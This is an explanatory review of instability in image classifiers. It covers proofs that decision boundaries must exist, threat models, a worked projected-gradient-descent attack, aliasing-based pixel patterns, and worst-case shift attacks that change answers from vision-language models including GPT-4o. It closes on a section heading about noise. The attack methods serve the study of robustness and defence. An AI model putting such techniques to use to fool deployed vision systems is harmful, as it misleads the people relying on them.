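# Natural Instability and Adaptive Attackers in Computer Vision: Why Understanding the First May Not Stop the Second

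## Abrupt changes in image classifiers, with and without an attacker

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "pig", "airliner" or "stop sign". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, so their behaviour comes from millions of numerical parameters fitted to labelled pictures during training, rather than from rules written by people. They do about as well as people on many standard tests, but a very small change to a picture can abruptly change the label they give it.

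An image classifier may stop labeling a *pig* correctly when the camera shifts by one pixel or the sensor adds a little noise. A benign discontinuity is a place where the output jumps under an ordinary change of image or scene that nobody made in order to cause an error. An adversarial example is an input that a person has altered on purpose so that the system errs while a human viewer notices nothing wrong. Researchers have studied adversarial examples in deep networks since 2013. According to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), these networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision after a decade of work.

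Researchers have found the causes of many abrupt changes that occur in image classifiers without an attacker, and some have built defences based on what they learned. They disagree about whether such a defence can stop an attacker who has studied it.

### From pixels to labels

A digital picture is a list of numbers. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset that researchers use for quick experiments, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers each. Pictures in ImageNet, a larger dataset with 1,000 classes, are usually represented by 150,528 numbers. Each picture is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and the difference between two pictures is the distance between their points.

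The network turns the list of pixel values into one score per class, and the class with the largest score is the label. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, write this as a function F from n pixel values to c scores, with the label of picture x given by the largest component of F(x). The scores vary continuously with the pixels, but the label can only jump from one class to another. If a photograph of a pig gradually fades into a photograph of an airliner, the label jumps at some point in the fade because the classifier has no label for anything in between. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs at which the classifier switches from one label to another.

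Turnbull and Čevora (2023), in *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task*, prove that no classifier design can avoid abrupt changes in label. Suppose every picture had some neighbourhood, however tiny, in which the label stayed the same. Then the pictures labelled "pig" would form an open set, meaning that a small neighbourhood around each one lies entirely inside the set. So would the pictures with any other label. These sets do not overlap, and together they fill the whole space. But a connected space, in which a continuous path joins any two pictures, cannot be split into separate open sets. So some picture has no neighbourhood in which the label stays the same. The proof assumes nothing about neural networks, and it also applies to people, in so far as they sort pictures into fixed classes.

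The theorem guarantees only that a boundary exists somewhere, perhaps among images that no camera will ever record. It does not establish how close the boundary comes to ordinary photographs or how sharply the scores change there. In *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance*, Badger (2023) points out that a continuous function can climb so steeply that it behaves like a discontinuous one. Badger compared how far a network's output moved under a small step in a damaging direction and under a small random step. The ratio between the two grew as the steps shrank in a trained classifier, but not in networks that reproduce their input and have no narrow layers.

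### Natural sources of instability

Turnbull and Čevora distinguish two kinds of instability. Formal instability means that for any distance ε above zero, some picture has another picture within ε of it with a different label. Every classifier with discrete labels has this. Computational instability is the same condition with a minimum set for ε, so that only changes above that size count. Classifiers can differ in computational instability, and the practical concern is how much of the space is unstable in this sense. They think the share is too small to be found often by chance.

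One proposed source of the instability, and the most mathematical, is symmetry. A pig moved three pixels to the left is still a pig, and so is its mirror image. If every picture in a small ball around one photograph should be labelled "pig", then so should every picture in the shifted, mirrored and rotated copies of that ball, and the number of copies grows roughly as the square of the number of pixels. The distance from a picture of an airliner to the nearest pig is the distance to the nearest of all those copies, which may be shorter than the distance to the original photograph and is never longer. Symmetry therefore gives the boundary many more chances to pass close to the airliner picture, though the argument does not establish how close it comes.

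Another source of abrupt changes is that the classifier must choose one label, even for a picture halfway between two classes. Output probabilities can express this uncertainty, and Turnbull and Čevora see more practical harm in false confidence near the boundary than in the boundary itself. People also find some images hard to classify, such as the puzzle pictures that mix small dogs with muffins.

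A photograph also loses information about an object's size, its depth and whatever is behind it. A wing and an ear can leave similar shapes on a sensor, and a person holding up a photograph of a traffic light may produce the same pixels as a real traffic light. Incomplete labelling makes this worse. Training datasets usually give each picture one label, so aenough photograph of a cat beside a dog is labelled "cat", and training penalises the network for detecting the dog.

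The authors propose four remedies based on this diagnosis: raising the resolution of the images, giving the classifier context, labeling everything in the training images, and limiting how often attackers can access the system. The last makes an attacker's search harder but does not change the classifier. The authors argue for all four on theoretical grounds and do not test any of them on a trained network.

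The advice on resolution also shows that a measure against accidental errors can look different when someone is trying to cause them. Bastounis and colleagues analyse a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and chooses between two classes by the sign of the total. To raise the total as much as possible, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most ε adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts ε where it is negative. This raises the total by n times ε times the average absolute weight. If that average stays the same, an image with four times as many pixels lets the attacker move the total four times as far under the same limit per pixel.

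### Pictures that people cannot tell apart

These arguments use a distance between pictures calculated from their pixel values. Kamberov's *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* starts instead from what a person can distinguish. Two inputs are Doppelgängers if, in a given context, the person cannot tell them apart, and they are adversarial Doppelgängers if the classifier also gives them different labels. One of his examples is a pair of cat pictures that look the same to most people. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, labels one "tabby" and the other "Persian".

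For each input, Kamberov defines the set of all inputs that a given person would confuse with it, and he uses these sets to define a notion of nearness called the perceptual topology. It differs from ordinary distance because a person can confuse A with B and B with C without confusing A with C. For example, someone who notices a change in a lamp's brightness only when it reaches ten percent can't tell a lamp at 100 from one at 109, or one at 109 from one at 118, but can tell 100 from 118. If the series continues in similarly small steps to 200, any rule that calls the first lamp dim and the last one bright must give different labels to two adjacent lamps that look the same to this person.

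Kamberov turns this into a criterion by grouping together all inputs that a chain of Doppelgängers connects. If there are at least as many groups as labels, a classifier without adversarial Doppelgängers exists, though it may be very rare. Otherwise, the classification problem is not well defined, and every classifier that uses all its labels will have adversarial Doppelgängers, however it is trained. Many everyday problems may have too few groups, because a slow enough morph from a cat to a dog would be a chain that puts both in the same group. But as with the theorem about boundaries, the guaranteed adversarial Doppelgängers may be in the middle of the morph, where the animal is half cat and half dog. Attackers exploit clear photographs, and the criterion does not explain why those should be at risk.

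### What an attacker may do

Bastounis and colleagues give a typical example in which a network correctly classifies a photograph of a peacock but labels three copies, indistinguishable by eye, "scorpion", "Rottweiler" and "toaster". An attacker who starts from a picture x with correct label c looks for a change δ, of size at most ε, such that x + δ gets a label other than c. The limit ε is called the perturbation budget, and the size of δ is measured with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of all the changes together. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, or about three percent of the range.

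The budget is a crude stand-in for the requirement that a person notice nothing wrong with the image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call it a highly limited model of real threats. They keep it because it allows exact measurement and because a system that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker may want any error or one particular wrong label. A white-box attacker has access to the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker has only its outputs, or similar models on which to prepare. Using an adversarial example made on one model against another is called a transfer attack. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, stresses that attack success rates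 are meaningful only under a defined threat model. The attacks discussed here also do not change the trained network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes them from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, and warns that a defence against one may not protect against the other.

A static attack is fixed in advance and run unchanged against every defence, while an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it must beat. Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows everything about how the system works except secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as a key. They think that evaluating a defence against static attacks alone is of very little use.

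Most experiments report two percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share for which no change within the budget causes an error. Nobody can search a region of 3,072 dimensions exhaustively, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the images that survive. As Salvatore and colleagues stress, this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may be found. Salvatore and colleagues use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that researchers run without tuning and whose results are used in public rankings. Corruption robustness is a separate measure, the average accuracy on images with noise, blur, weather effects or compression chosen without regard to the model.

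### Projected gradient descent on two pixels

The attack that serves as the usual yardstick, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ].

L is the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse for the true label. The gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel brightens. The sign function keeps only the direction, up or down, and α is the length of the step. The projection Π returns any pixel that has left the allowed budget to the nearest allowed value.

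Take a picture with only two grey pixels, p and q, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier that knows only cats and dogs. Let its cat score minus its dog score be

m = 0.55 − p + 20(q − 0.46)²,

so that the label is "cat" when m is positive and "dog" when it is negative. The original picture is (0.50, 0.50), where m is 0.082. The attacker has an L-infinity budget of 0.10, which keeps both pixels between 0.40 and 0.60, and takes steps of 0.04.

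| Step | p | q | m | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 | +0.082 | cat |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | +0.010 | cat |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.46 | −0.030 | dog |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.46 | −0.050 | dog |

The loss rises as m falls. At the start, m falls if p brightens and rises if q brightens, so the attacker brightens p and darkens q. After step 1, the slope for q is exactly zero, so only p changes in step 2, and the label flips. Step 3 would raise p to 0.62, which is outside the budget, so the projection returns it to 0.60.

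The attacker has to recompute the gradient at every step. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses only the first gradient and takes a single step of the maximum allowed size. Here it would land on (0.60, 0.40), where m is +0.022 and the label is still "cat", because q has overshot. Picking a point at random is a decent strategy in two dimensions, since it would find an error one time in twelve within the allowed square.

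With real networks, Mądry and colleagues start PGD from many random points within the budget, in case one run gets stuck on a minor peak of the loss. They tried 100,000 starting points on individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjecture that no attack using gradients alone will do much better, though they acknowledge that isolated higher peaks could exist.

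### The objection and the contrary view

The case against relying on knowledge of natural failures runs as follows.

1. Natural failures come up by chance. Noise, blur and small shifts arise without regard to the model, so the risk depends on how often they hit an error.
2. An attacker searches. The risk then depends on whether any error lies within reach, however rare it is.
3. The designers fix their defence first, and the attacker moves afterwards, knowing what they did.
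4. So an understanding of natural failures supplies a baseline, but neither it nor a defence built on it can by itself show that an adaptive attacker will fail.

A deliberate search can find failures that random testing rarely exposes. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared attacks with random changes on ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet network. They found a successful attack for 94.2 percent of the images. They then tested each of these images with 2,000 random changes, each up to ten times as large as the smallest attack they had found on that image, and only 2.5 percent of them ever changed label.

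*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified. If the designers revise the defence, the attacker may revise the attack too. A defence can stop PGD, for instance, by making the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. An attacker who suspects this, which is called gradient masking, can estimate the gradients from the model's outputs or use a different loss. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose designers had tried to evaluate them adaptively. No single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen.

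Recent surveys of neighbouring fields also separate natural failures from attacks. *Physical AI* calls for adversarial testing in addition to the evaluation of natural failures. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews networks that predict the consequences of actions, treats accidents and attacks separately because they rest on different causal assumptions.

The contrary view starts from the fact that even a well-informed attacker can only find errors that exist. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) defines both kinds of robustness in terms of the error set, which contains every input that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted image falls outside this set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image lies farther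 from it than ε, the attacker's budget. On this account, natural and adversarial errors are "two manifestations of the same underlying phenomenon", and progress on one should accompany progress on the other. Removing whatever gives the error set its shape should then move the set farther from ordinary images. If it moved beyond the attacker's budget, knowing the defence would not help the attacker.

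Kamberov proves something close to this for a special case. If a classification problem is well defined and every input's set of Doppelgängers has non-negligible probability, then a sufficiently accurate classifier's only mistakes are adversarial Doppelgängers, and only improving its accuracy can make it more robust. The accuracy requirement is severe. If a class is a million times as probable as the set of Doppelgängers around one of its pictures, the classifier must recognise more than 99.9999 percent of that class before the result applies.

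Measurements of both kinds of robustness on the same networks partly support each side. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in many ways, three of which are shown below. The noise column counts only images that the network classified correctly without noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy under small random noise |
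|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0% | 97.64% |
| With random noise added | 94.17% | 0% | 99.12% |
| With PGD attacks added | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% |

Training on noise removed most of the errors on noisy images but gave no measurable protection against the search, as the objection predicts. Training on attacks improved both, which is consistent with the idea that both kinds of error come from a shared set. Ford and colleagues found that noise training moved the nearest error farther away on average. This is compatible with the lack of protection, because the nearest error can be farther away and still within the attacker's budget.

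Researchers disagree about whether there is a single cause. Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric one. On CIFAR-10, where inputs have 3,072 dimensions, the set that an ordinary network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat" has about 3,060 dimensions, while they estimate that natural photographs of a class have about 20. A set with nearly as many dimensions as the whole space passes close to every picture, and across 18 networks, robust accuracy rose as this dimension fell. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) instead distinguishes two kinds of attack. Some add or remove real but fragile patterns in the data, which help predict the label but can be reversed by a small change. Others, which the paper calls adversarial bugs, do not directly use such patterns. If this distinction is right, fixing one kind could leave the other in place.

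Part of the disagreement can be tested by building a defence on an insight into natural images. If natural and adversarial errors share a cause and the defence removes it, robust accuracy should stay high when an attacker who knows the defence uses everything the threat model allows. If the objection is right, the defence may do well against static attacks but fail against an attack written for it.

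## Small shifts of the image and the aliasing behind them

Turning a camera very slightly shifts the whole picture by a pixel. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often such a shift changes the label. They tested six trained convolutional networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These networks slide small filters across the picture and were then the standard design for image classifiers. When the researchers moved the frame of the photograph diagonally by one pixel, ResNet50 changed its label for 6 or 14 percent of images, depending on which of two software packages supplied the network. When they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it there by one pixel, the label changed for 20 or 29 percent. They used the same kind of shift for every image and did not search for one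 that would change the label.

This is puzzling because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. If a dog moves one pixel to the right, the filters' responses should move with it. Many networks base the label on the total response across the picture, and that total should stay the same.

### Samples that the network throws away

This happens because many layers have a stride of two, which saves computation by keeping responses only at every second row and column. According to the sampling theorem, regularly spaced samples capture a signal fully only if there are at least two for each cycle of its finest detail. Finer detail shows up in the samples as a coarser pattern that the original did not contain, an effect called aliasing. This is why a striped shirt can seem to ripple on television. The usual remedy is to blur the signal before sampling it, which removes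 the detail that the samples cannot represent.

The table below is a smaller version of a one-dimensional example from Azulay and Weiss, with an extra row for sampling without a blur. In the example, a filter has found a feature at one position, and the network will later add up the responses. In the third column, the image has moved by one position.

| Stage | Feature in second place | Feature in third place | Totals |
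|---|---|---|---|
| Filter responses | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Every second value kept, no blur | 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 and 1 |
| Responses blurred | 1 2 1 0 0 | 0 1 2 1 0 | 4 and 4 |
| Every second blurred value kept | 1 1 0 | 0 2 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Values below 2 then set to zero | 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 | 0 and 2 |

Without the blur, the total depends on whether the feature falls on a position that the layer keeps. The blur makes the totals equal, but the last row shows how the next layer can make them unequal again. Networks need nonlinear steps between their filters, usually a ReLU, which sets every value below a threshold to zero. This creates sharp edges, which reintroduce fine detail that the blur had removed.

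The strides of successive layers multiply. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks tested, the combined stride is about 60, so the output is certain to stay the same for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) shows this on a small scale with handwritten digits, where accuracy peaks when the shift matches the stride and dips in between.

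Networks usually train on randomly placed crops of each photograph, but this only partly makes up for the problem. Azulay and Weiss found that networks learn to ignore shifts mainly in pictures that resemble the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and nearly every Tibetan terrier in ImageNet appears in close-up. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical photographs, but it changed the label of the least typical ones nearly 30 percent of the time.

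### Repairs, and an attacker who can only move the picture

Pooling layers shrink the picture by keeping the largest response in each small neighbourhood. In 2019, Richard Zhang proposed blurred pooling, which computes this maximum at every position, blurs the result and only then discards samples. Azulay and Weiss tested networks with blurred pooling and found that a one-pixel shift on the black background still changed the label about 15 percent of the time, which they attribute to the nonlinear steps. On CIFAR-10, they also trained a network that never discards samples. It was fully shift-invariant and about as accurate as a similar network with strides, but this design takes too much computation for large pictures.

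Polyphase sampling, which Anadi Chaman and Ivan Dokmanić introduced, preserves fine detail and changes which samples are kept. A layer with stride two can keep either the odd or the even positions. An ordinary layer always keeps the same ones, while a polyphase layer keeps whichever set has more energy, a measure of the overall size of its values. If the image shifts by one position, the two sets of values swap positions and the layer still keeps the same values. This works exactly for circular shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on one side comes back on the other. When a real camera moves, that column disappears and a new part of the scene enters.

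In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested realistic shifts on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always keeping the object in view. They compared random shifts with the worst an attacker could choose. For ResNet50, a random one-pixel shift changed the label 5.5 percent of the time, while an attacker choosing a one-pixel shift could change it for about 14 percent of the images. With shifts of up to nine pixels, the figures were 8 and 30 percent. They were lower, at 4 and 16 percent, for DINOv2, a much larger network that Meta trained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures, but the attacker's advantage was just as large in proportion.

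Vision transformers such as DINOv2 cut the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and process each patch as a unit, which acts like a stride as long as the patch. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) treats the position of the patch grid as a separate source of aliasing. Averaging the outputs for four grid positions improved DINOv2's labelling of individual pixels in everyday scenes from 43.77 to 45.16 on a 100-point overlap score, without retraining but with about four times the computation.

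*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) compares ways to make the transformer XCiT less sensitive to shifts, using ImageNet. The paper's own version blurs before each reduction in size and computes the nonlinear steps at a higher resolution, so that the detail they add can be filtered out. The attacker could try all 169 circular shifts on a grid, in steps of either a whole or half a pixel.

| XCiT-Small network | Clean accuracy | Same label after random whole-pixel shift | Accuracy, worst whole-pixel shift | Accuracy, worst half-pixel shift | Training time |
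|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% | 91.4% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 69 hours |
| Polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 100% | 81.3% | 78.2% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 81.3% | 81.1% | 487 hours |

Understanding the natural failure was enough against this attacker. The polyphase network gives the same output for every whole-pixel circular shift, so even an attacker who knows exactly how it works cannot use these shifts to change the output. The guarantee does not cover half-pixel shifts, and the attacker gains about three points by using them. The alias-free network closes most of that gap but takes seven times the ordinary training time.

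Shifman and Weiss obtained a guarantee for realistic shifts too. Their method scores every possible crop of the picture by a fixed rule and classifies only the crop with the highest score. After a small shift, nearly all the same crops are still available, so the same one usually wins. If the picture is n pixels wide, the crop k, and the attacker may move the picture by Δ pixels, the chance of success is at most

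1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²,

provided that the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the picture. For a 256-pixel picture, a 150-pixel crop and a one-pixel shift, this is about 7 percent. On DINOv2, the method cut the success rate of the worst one-pixel shift from 6.6 to 1.3 percent and cost about 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

Designers of larger systems have not routinely adopted such guarantees. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They shifted each of 560 pictures sideways by up to 16 pixels, again with wraparound. At least one of these shifts changed the answer for 19 percent of the pictures with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and for 17 percent with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A single shift changed 7 or 8 percent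 of the answers on average. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, but "no" after the picture was shifted by two pixels. The model's probability for "yes" had changed by a large amount, so the change in its answer did not come from a near tie.

### A pattern hidden in the surviving samples

An attacker who can change individual pixels has many more options than 169 shifts. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) shows how such an attacker could exploit aliasing directly. The paper's toy system measures horizontal changes in brightness and keeps only every second row and column. The attacker writes a pattern into the pixels the system keeps and uses the others to hide it.

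Suppose a row consists of eight grey pixels with the value 100, and the attacker changes them to

108, 92, 108, 92, 92, 108, 92, 108.

Each neighbouring pair still averages 100, so the row looks grey from a normal distance. But a layer that keeps only the first, third, fifth and seventh pixels gets 108, 108, 92, 92, so it detects an edge that nobody can see in the picture. Every change is within a budget of 8/255. Blurring before sampling would remove most of the pattern.

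This suggests that anti-aliasing should also be a defence, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba found that blurring alone was not enough. On typical inputs, a fourth-degree polynomial closely approximates a ReLU, and one can calculate how much blurring and extra resolution keeps such a polynomial free of aliasing. But an attacker can supply atypical inputs. If a picture contains unusually strong fine detail, a small leftover aliasing error can be large compared with the legitimate signal.

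They therefore changed the ReLU as well. An ordinary ReLU may set nearly all the values in a channel (the responses of one filter) to zero, which distorts the signal severely. Their Quantile ReLU is

max(Z + max(−Z_q, 0), 0),

where Z is a value in the channel and Z_q is the value below which a share q of the channel lies. With q at 0.4, the formula raises the whole channel, if necessary, until no more than 40 percent of its values are below zero. The other 60 percent keep their differences from each other. On VGG-11, a simple older network, this added little to blurring. On ResNet-50, blurring alone did much worse than the two together.

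The next table gives their results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 under PGD with an L-infinity budget. Adversarial training means training the network on attacked images. When they combined it with anti-aliasing, they modified only the first two of the network's five blocks.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.63% | 11.73% | 0.39% | 0.00% |
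| Blurring the input once | 90.80% | 29.66% | 3.97% | 0.03% |
| Full anti-aliasing | 87.44% | 61.67% | 25.71% | 5.65% |
| Adversarial training | 83.58% | 74.66% | 63.85% | 42.08% |
| Adversarial training and anti-aliasing | 82.95% | 74.20% | 62.63% | 39.50% |

Full anti-aliasing greatly improved accuracy at the smallest budget, which supports the idea that attacks on ordinary networks partly exploit aliasing. At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly all of the benefit was gone. Adding anti-aliasing to adversarial training slightly lowered accuracy under this attack but raised it under PGD with an L2 budget, from 22.28 to 38.29 percent at the largest setting.

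All these figures come from PGD with 20 steps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba consider this a strongly adapted attack because it uses the exact gradients of the modified network. They also think gradient masking is not a concern, since the network is differentiable throughout and behaves the same way in training and in use. That rules out some forms of masking, but usable gradients do not guarantee that 20 steps will find the worst change. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of 64-pixel pictures, the combined defence scored 54.98 percent under L2 attacks at the smallest budget and 47.10 percent at four times that budget. This slow decline could mean that the network is robust or that the attack got stuck. Testing with more steps, several random starts and a different loss would help distinguish between these explanations.

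A later repair shows the difference between natural and adversarial robustness more clearly. *Fix your downsampling ASAP!* (Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) removes fine detail in the frequency domain, where a picture is a sum of waves and a layer can delete the shortest ones exactly. The method also smooths the cut-off to avoid ripples around edges. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it raised accuracy on pictures with noise, blur and other common corruptions from 40.80 to 50.76 percent. Accuracy under the one-step fast gradient sign method rose from 36.00 to 57.72 percent. But under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, accuracy rose only from 0.07 to 0.67 percent, even though the attacker could change each pixel by only one brightness step. Testing only on corruptions and the one-step attack would have made the network look much safer than it was.

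The repair was more useful as an aid to adversarial training. Training on one-step attacks takes little compute, but it sometimes produces a network that resists those attacks and fails against PGD. With ordinary downsampling, a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 averaged 21 percent accuracy under PGD at 8/255, and results varied widely between training runs. With the repair, average accuracy rose to 33 percent and results varied little.

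Shifting a picture can also disrupt an attack prepared in advance. *SmoothShift* (2026) reports that moving an attacked picture by three pixels restored the correct answer in LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, while a shift of fourteen pixels, the width of its patches, helped much less. Most shifts also weakened the attacks on Qwen3.5-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, except shifts of one or two whole patches. The attacker had optimised the changes to the picture for a particular alignment with the patch grid. An attacker who knew that the defender would always shift by three pixels could optimise the changes for the shifted picture instead, but a random shift would force the attacker to find a change that works for many alignments.

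### When ignoring position makes a classifier easier to fool

The repairs so far have either helped against attackers or made no difference, but Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, argue that making a network fully shift-invariant can make it less robust to them. Their simplest example has two pictures, each with a one-pixel dot on a grey background. Grey has the value 0, the white dot 1 and the black dot −1. When both dots are in the same place, the pictures are 2 apart in the L2 norm. A linear classifier that gives all its weight to that pixel has a margin, the gap it leaves between the classes, equal to the full distance of 2.

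Now suppose that the classifier must also give the right label when the dot is anywhere else. Take weights w whose overall length is 1, and let d be the number of pixels. Averaged over all positions, the white dot's score is the sum of the weights divided by d, and the black dot's score is minus that number. The margin cannot be larger than the difference between these averages. The sum of the weights is largest when they are all equal, in which case each is 1/√d and the sum is √d. The largest possible margin is therefore

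2 × √d / d = 2/√d.

For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, d is 1,024 and the margin is 0.0625. The boundary is halfway between the classes, so an attacker can reach it from the white dot by darkening every pixel by 1/1,024, which leaves the dot at nearly full brightness.

Singla and colleagues prove in general that a shift-invariant linear classifier can separate pictures only by their overall brightness. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network trained on the two dots learns this same boundary. In their experiments with networks of ordinary size, a shift-invariant convolutional network failed after a change of only about 1/√d, compared with about 1 for a fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights.

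This example makes Turnbull and Čevora's argument from symmetry concrete. Its small margin comes from the combination of shift invariance and the simple boundary that the network learns, not from the shifted copies alone. A white dot and a black dot are at least √2 apart wherever they are, so a classifier that assigned each image the class of its nearest shifted copy would withstand any change shorter than about 0.71. That classifier would also be shift-invariant, but not linear.

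Singla and colleagues then tested networks on real datasets. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained networks with one convolutional layer and varied only the padding around the picture. Without padding, the network gave the same label after a random shift 18 percent of the time. As padding increased, this consistency rose to 98 percent and accuracy under PGD fell. Fully connected networks, with a consistency of 16 to 21 percent, also withstood PGD better than fully invariant ones on MNIST and on similar pictures of clothing. On photographs of house numbers, ResNets had much higher clean accuracy than fully connected networks but lower accuracy under strong attacks.

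The comparison on larger pictures used existing designs. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, had a consistency of 35 percent and a fully connected network 29 percent, while every ResNet was above 75. The two less consistent networks had lower clean accuracy, but their accuracy fell more slowly as the attack grew stronger. On ImageNet, AlexNet had a consistency of 78 percent and the other convolutional networks were above 85, and AlexNet was again the most robust. Two vision transformers, at 78 and 84 percent, were more robust than two large ResNets at 87 and 88.

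The ImageNet comparison is weak evidence about the cause, because AlexNet, ResNets and transformers differ in much more than their response to shifts. The experiment with padding isolates invariance better, but it uses a tiny network and simple digits. The attack also used only ten PGD steps from one random start, and all the shifts were circular.

Their own synthetic data show that invariance can also increase the distance to an adversarial example. When each class consisted of 50 randomly chosen patterns, the average distance was 0.113 for the fully connected network and 0.033 for the invariant one. When the classes consisted of waves of different frequencies, it was 0.129 for the fully connected network and 0.272 for the invariant one. Invariance adds many new kinds of picture for the classifier to handle when the patterns are random, but none when they are waves, because a shifted wave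 is only a mixture of two basic waves.

These results are compatible with the gains from anti-aliasing at small budgets. Blurring removes fine detail that an attacker could use, but making a classifier fully shift-invariant also means losing information about position that it could use. A repair may have both effects, so its overall effect on robustness depends on which matters more for the given images.

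### Rotation

In *A rotation and a translation suffice* (2017), Logan Engstrom and colleagues had already treated ordinary rotations and shifts as an attack. Their attacker chooses an angle and a shift for each picture instead of applying them at random. As a remedy, they proposed training on more rotated and shifted pictures. Azulay and Weiss tried this for shifts on CIFAR-10 and found that it helped mainly with the kinds of change used in training.

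Rotation remains a natural source of instability in newer systems. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compares the internal representations that several vision systems produce for an image and its rotated copy. In every system, the two representations became less similar as the angle of rotation grew, and similarity fell most steeply in DINOv2.

Making a network ignore rotation may reduce its adversarial robustness, as making it ignore shifts can. Singla and colleagues cite experiments by Kamath and colleagues (2020), who increased rotation invariance both by training on rotated pictures and by using group-equivariant networks, whose internal responses rotate along with the picture. Adversarial robustness fell in both cases.

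Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, report the opposite. They added rotation- and scale-equivariant layers to convolutional networks and found higher accuracy under fast gradient sign method and PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. Their best design runs ordinary and equivariant layers side by side and combines the results, so it does not impose full invariance on the network. This may explain part of the disagreement.

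Their theory supports the defence less than their experiments do. One theorem shows that the network is equally sensitive to small changes in a picture and in its rotated copies, but that sensitivity can still be high. Another predicts that an equivariant network varies little when a change resembles a rotation or rescaling and much more when it does not, and an attacker with a pixel budget can choose changes that resemble neither.

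## Random noise and the distance to the nearest error

Photographs taken in poor light are grainy because the sensor adds a small random error to every pixel value. The usual model of this grain is Gaussian noise, which changes each value by an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve. The width of the curve, σ, sets the strength of the noise. If black is 0 and white is 1, noise with σ = 0.1 typically changes a value by about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. Such noise sometimes changes the label a classifier gives an image, even without an attacker.

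Ford and colleagues make the best case that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images are the same phenomenon. They argue that if a classifier gets even a small share of the noisy copies of a picture wrong, there should be an error very close to the picture itself. Adversarial examples would then be about as close as we should expect from the classifier's performance in noise.

### From an error rate to a distance

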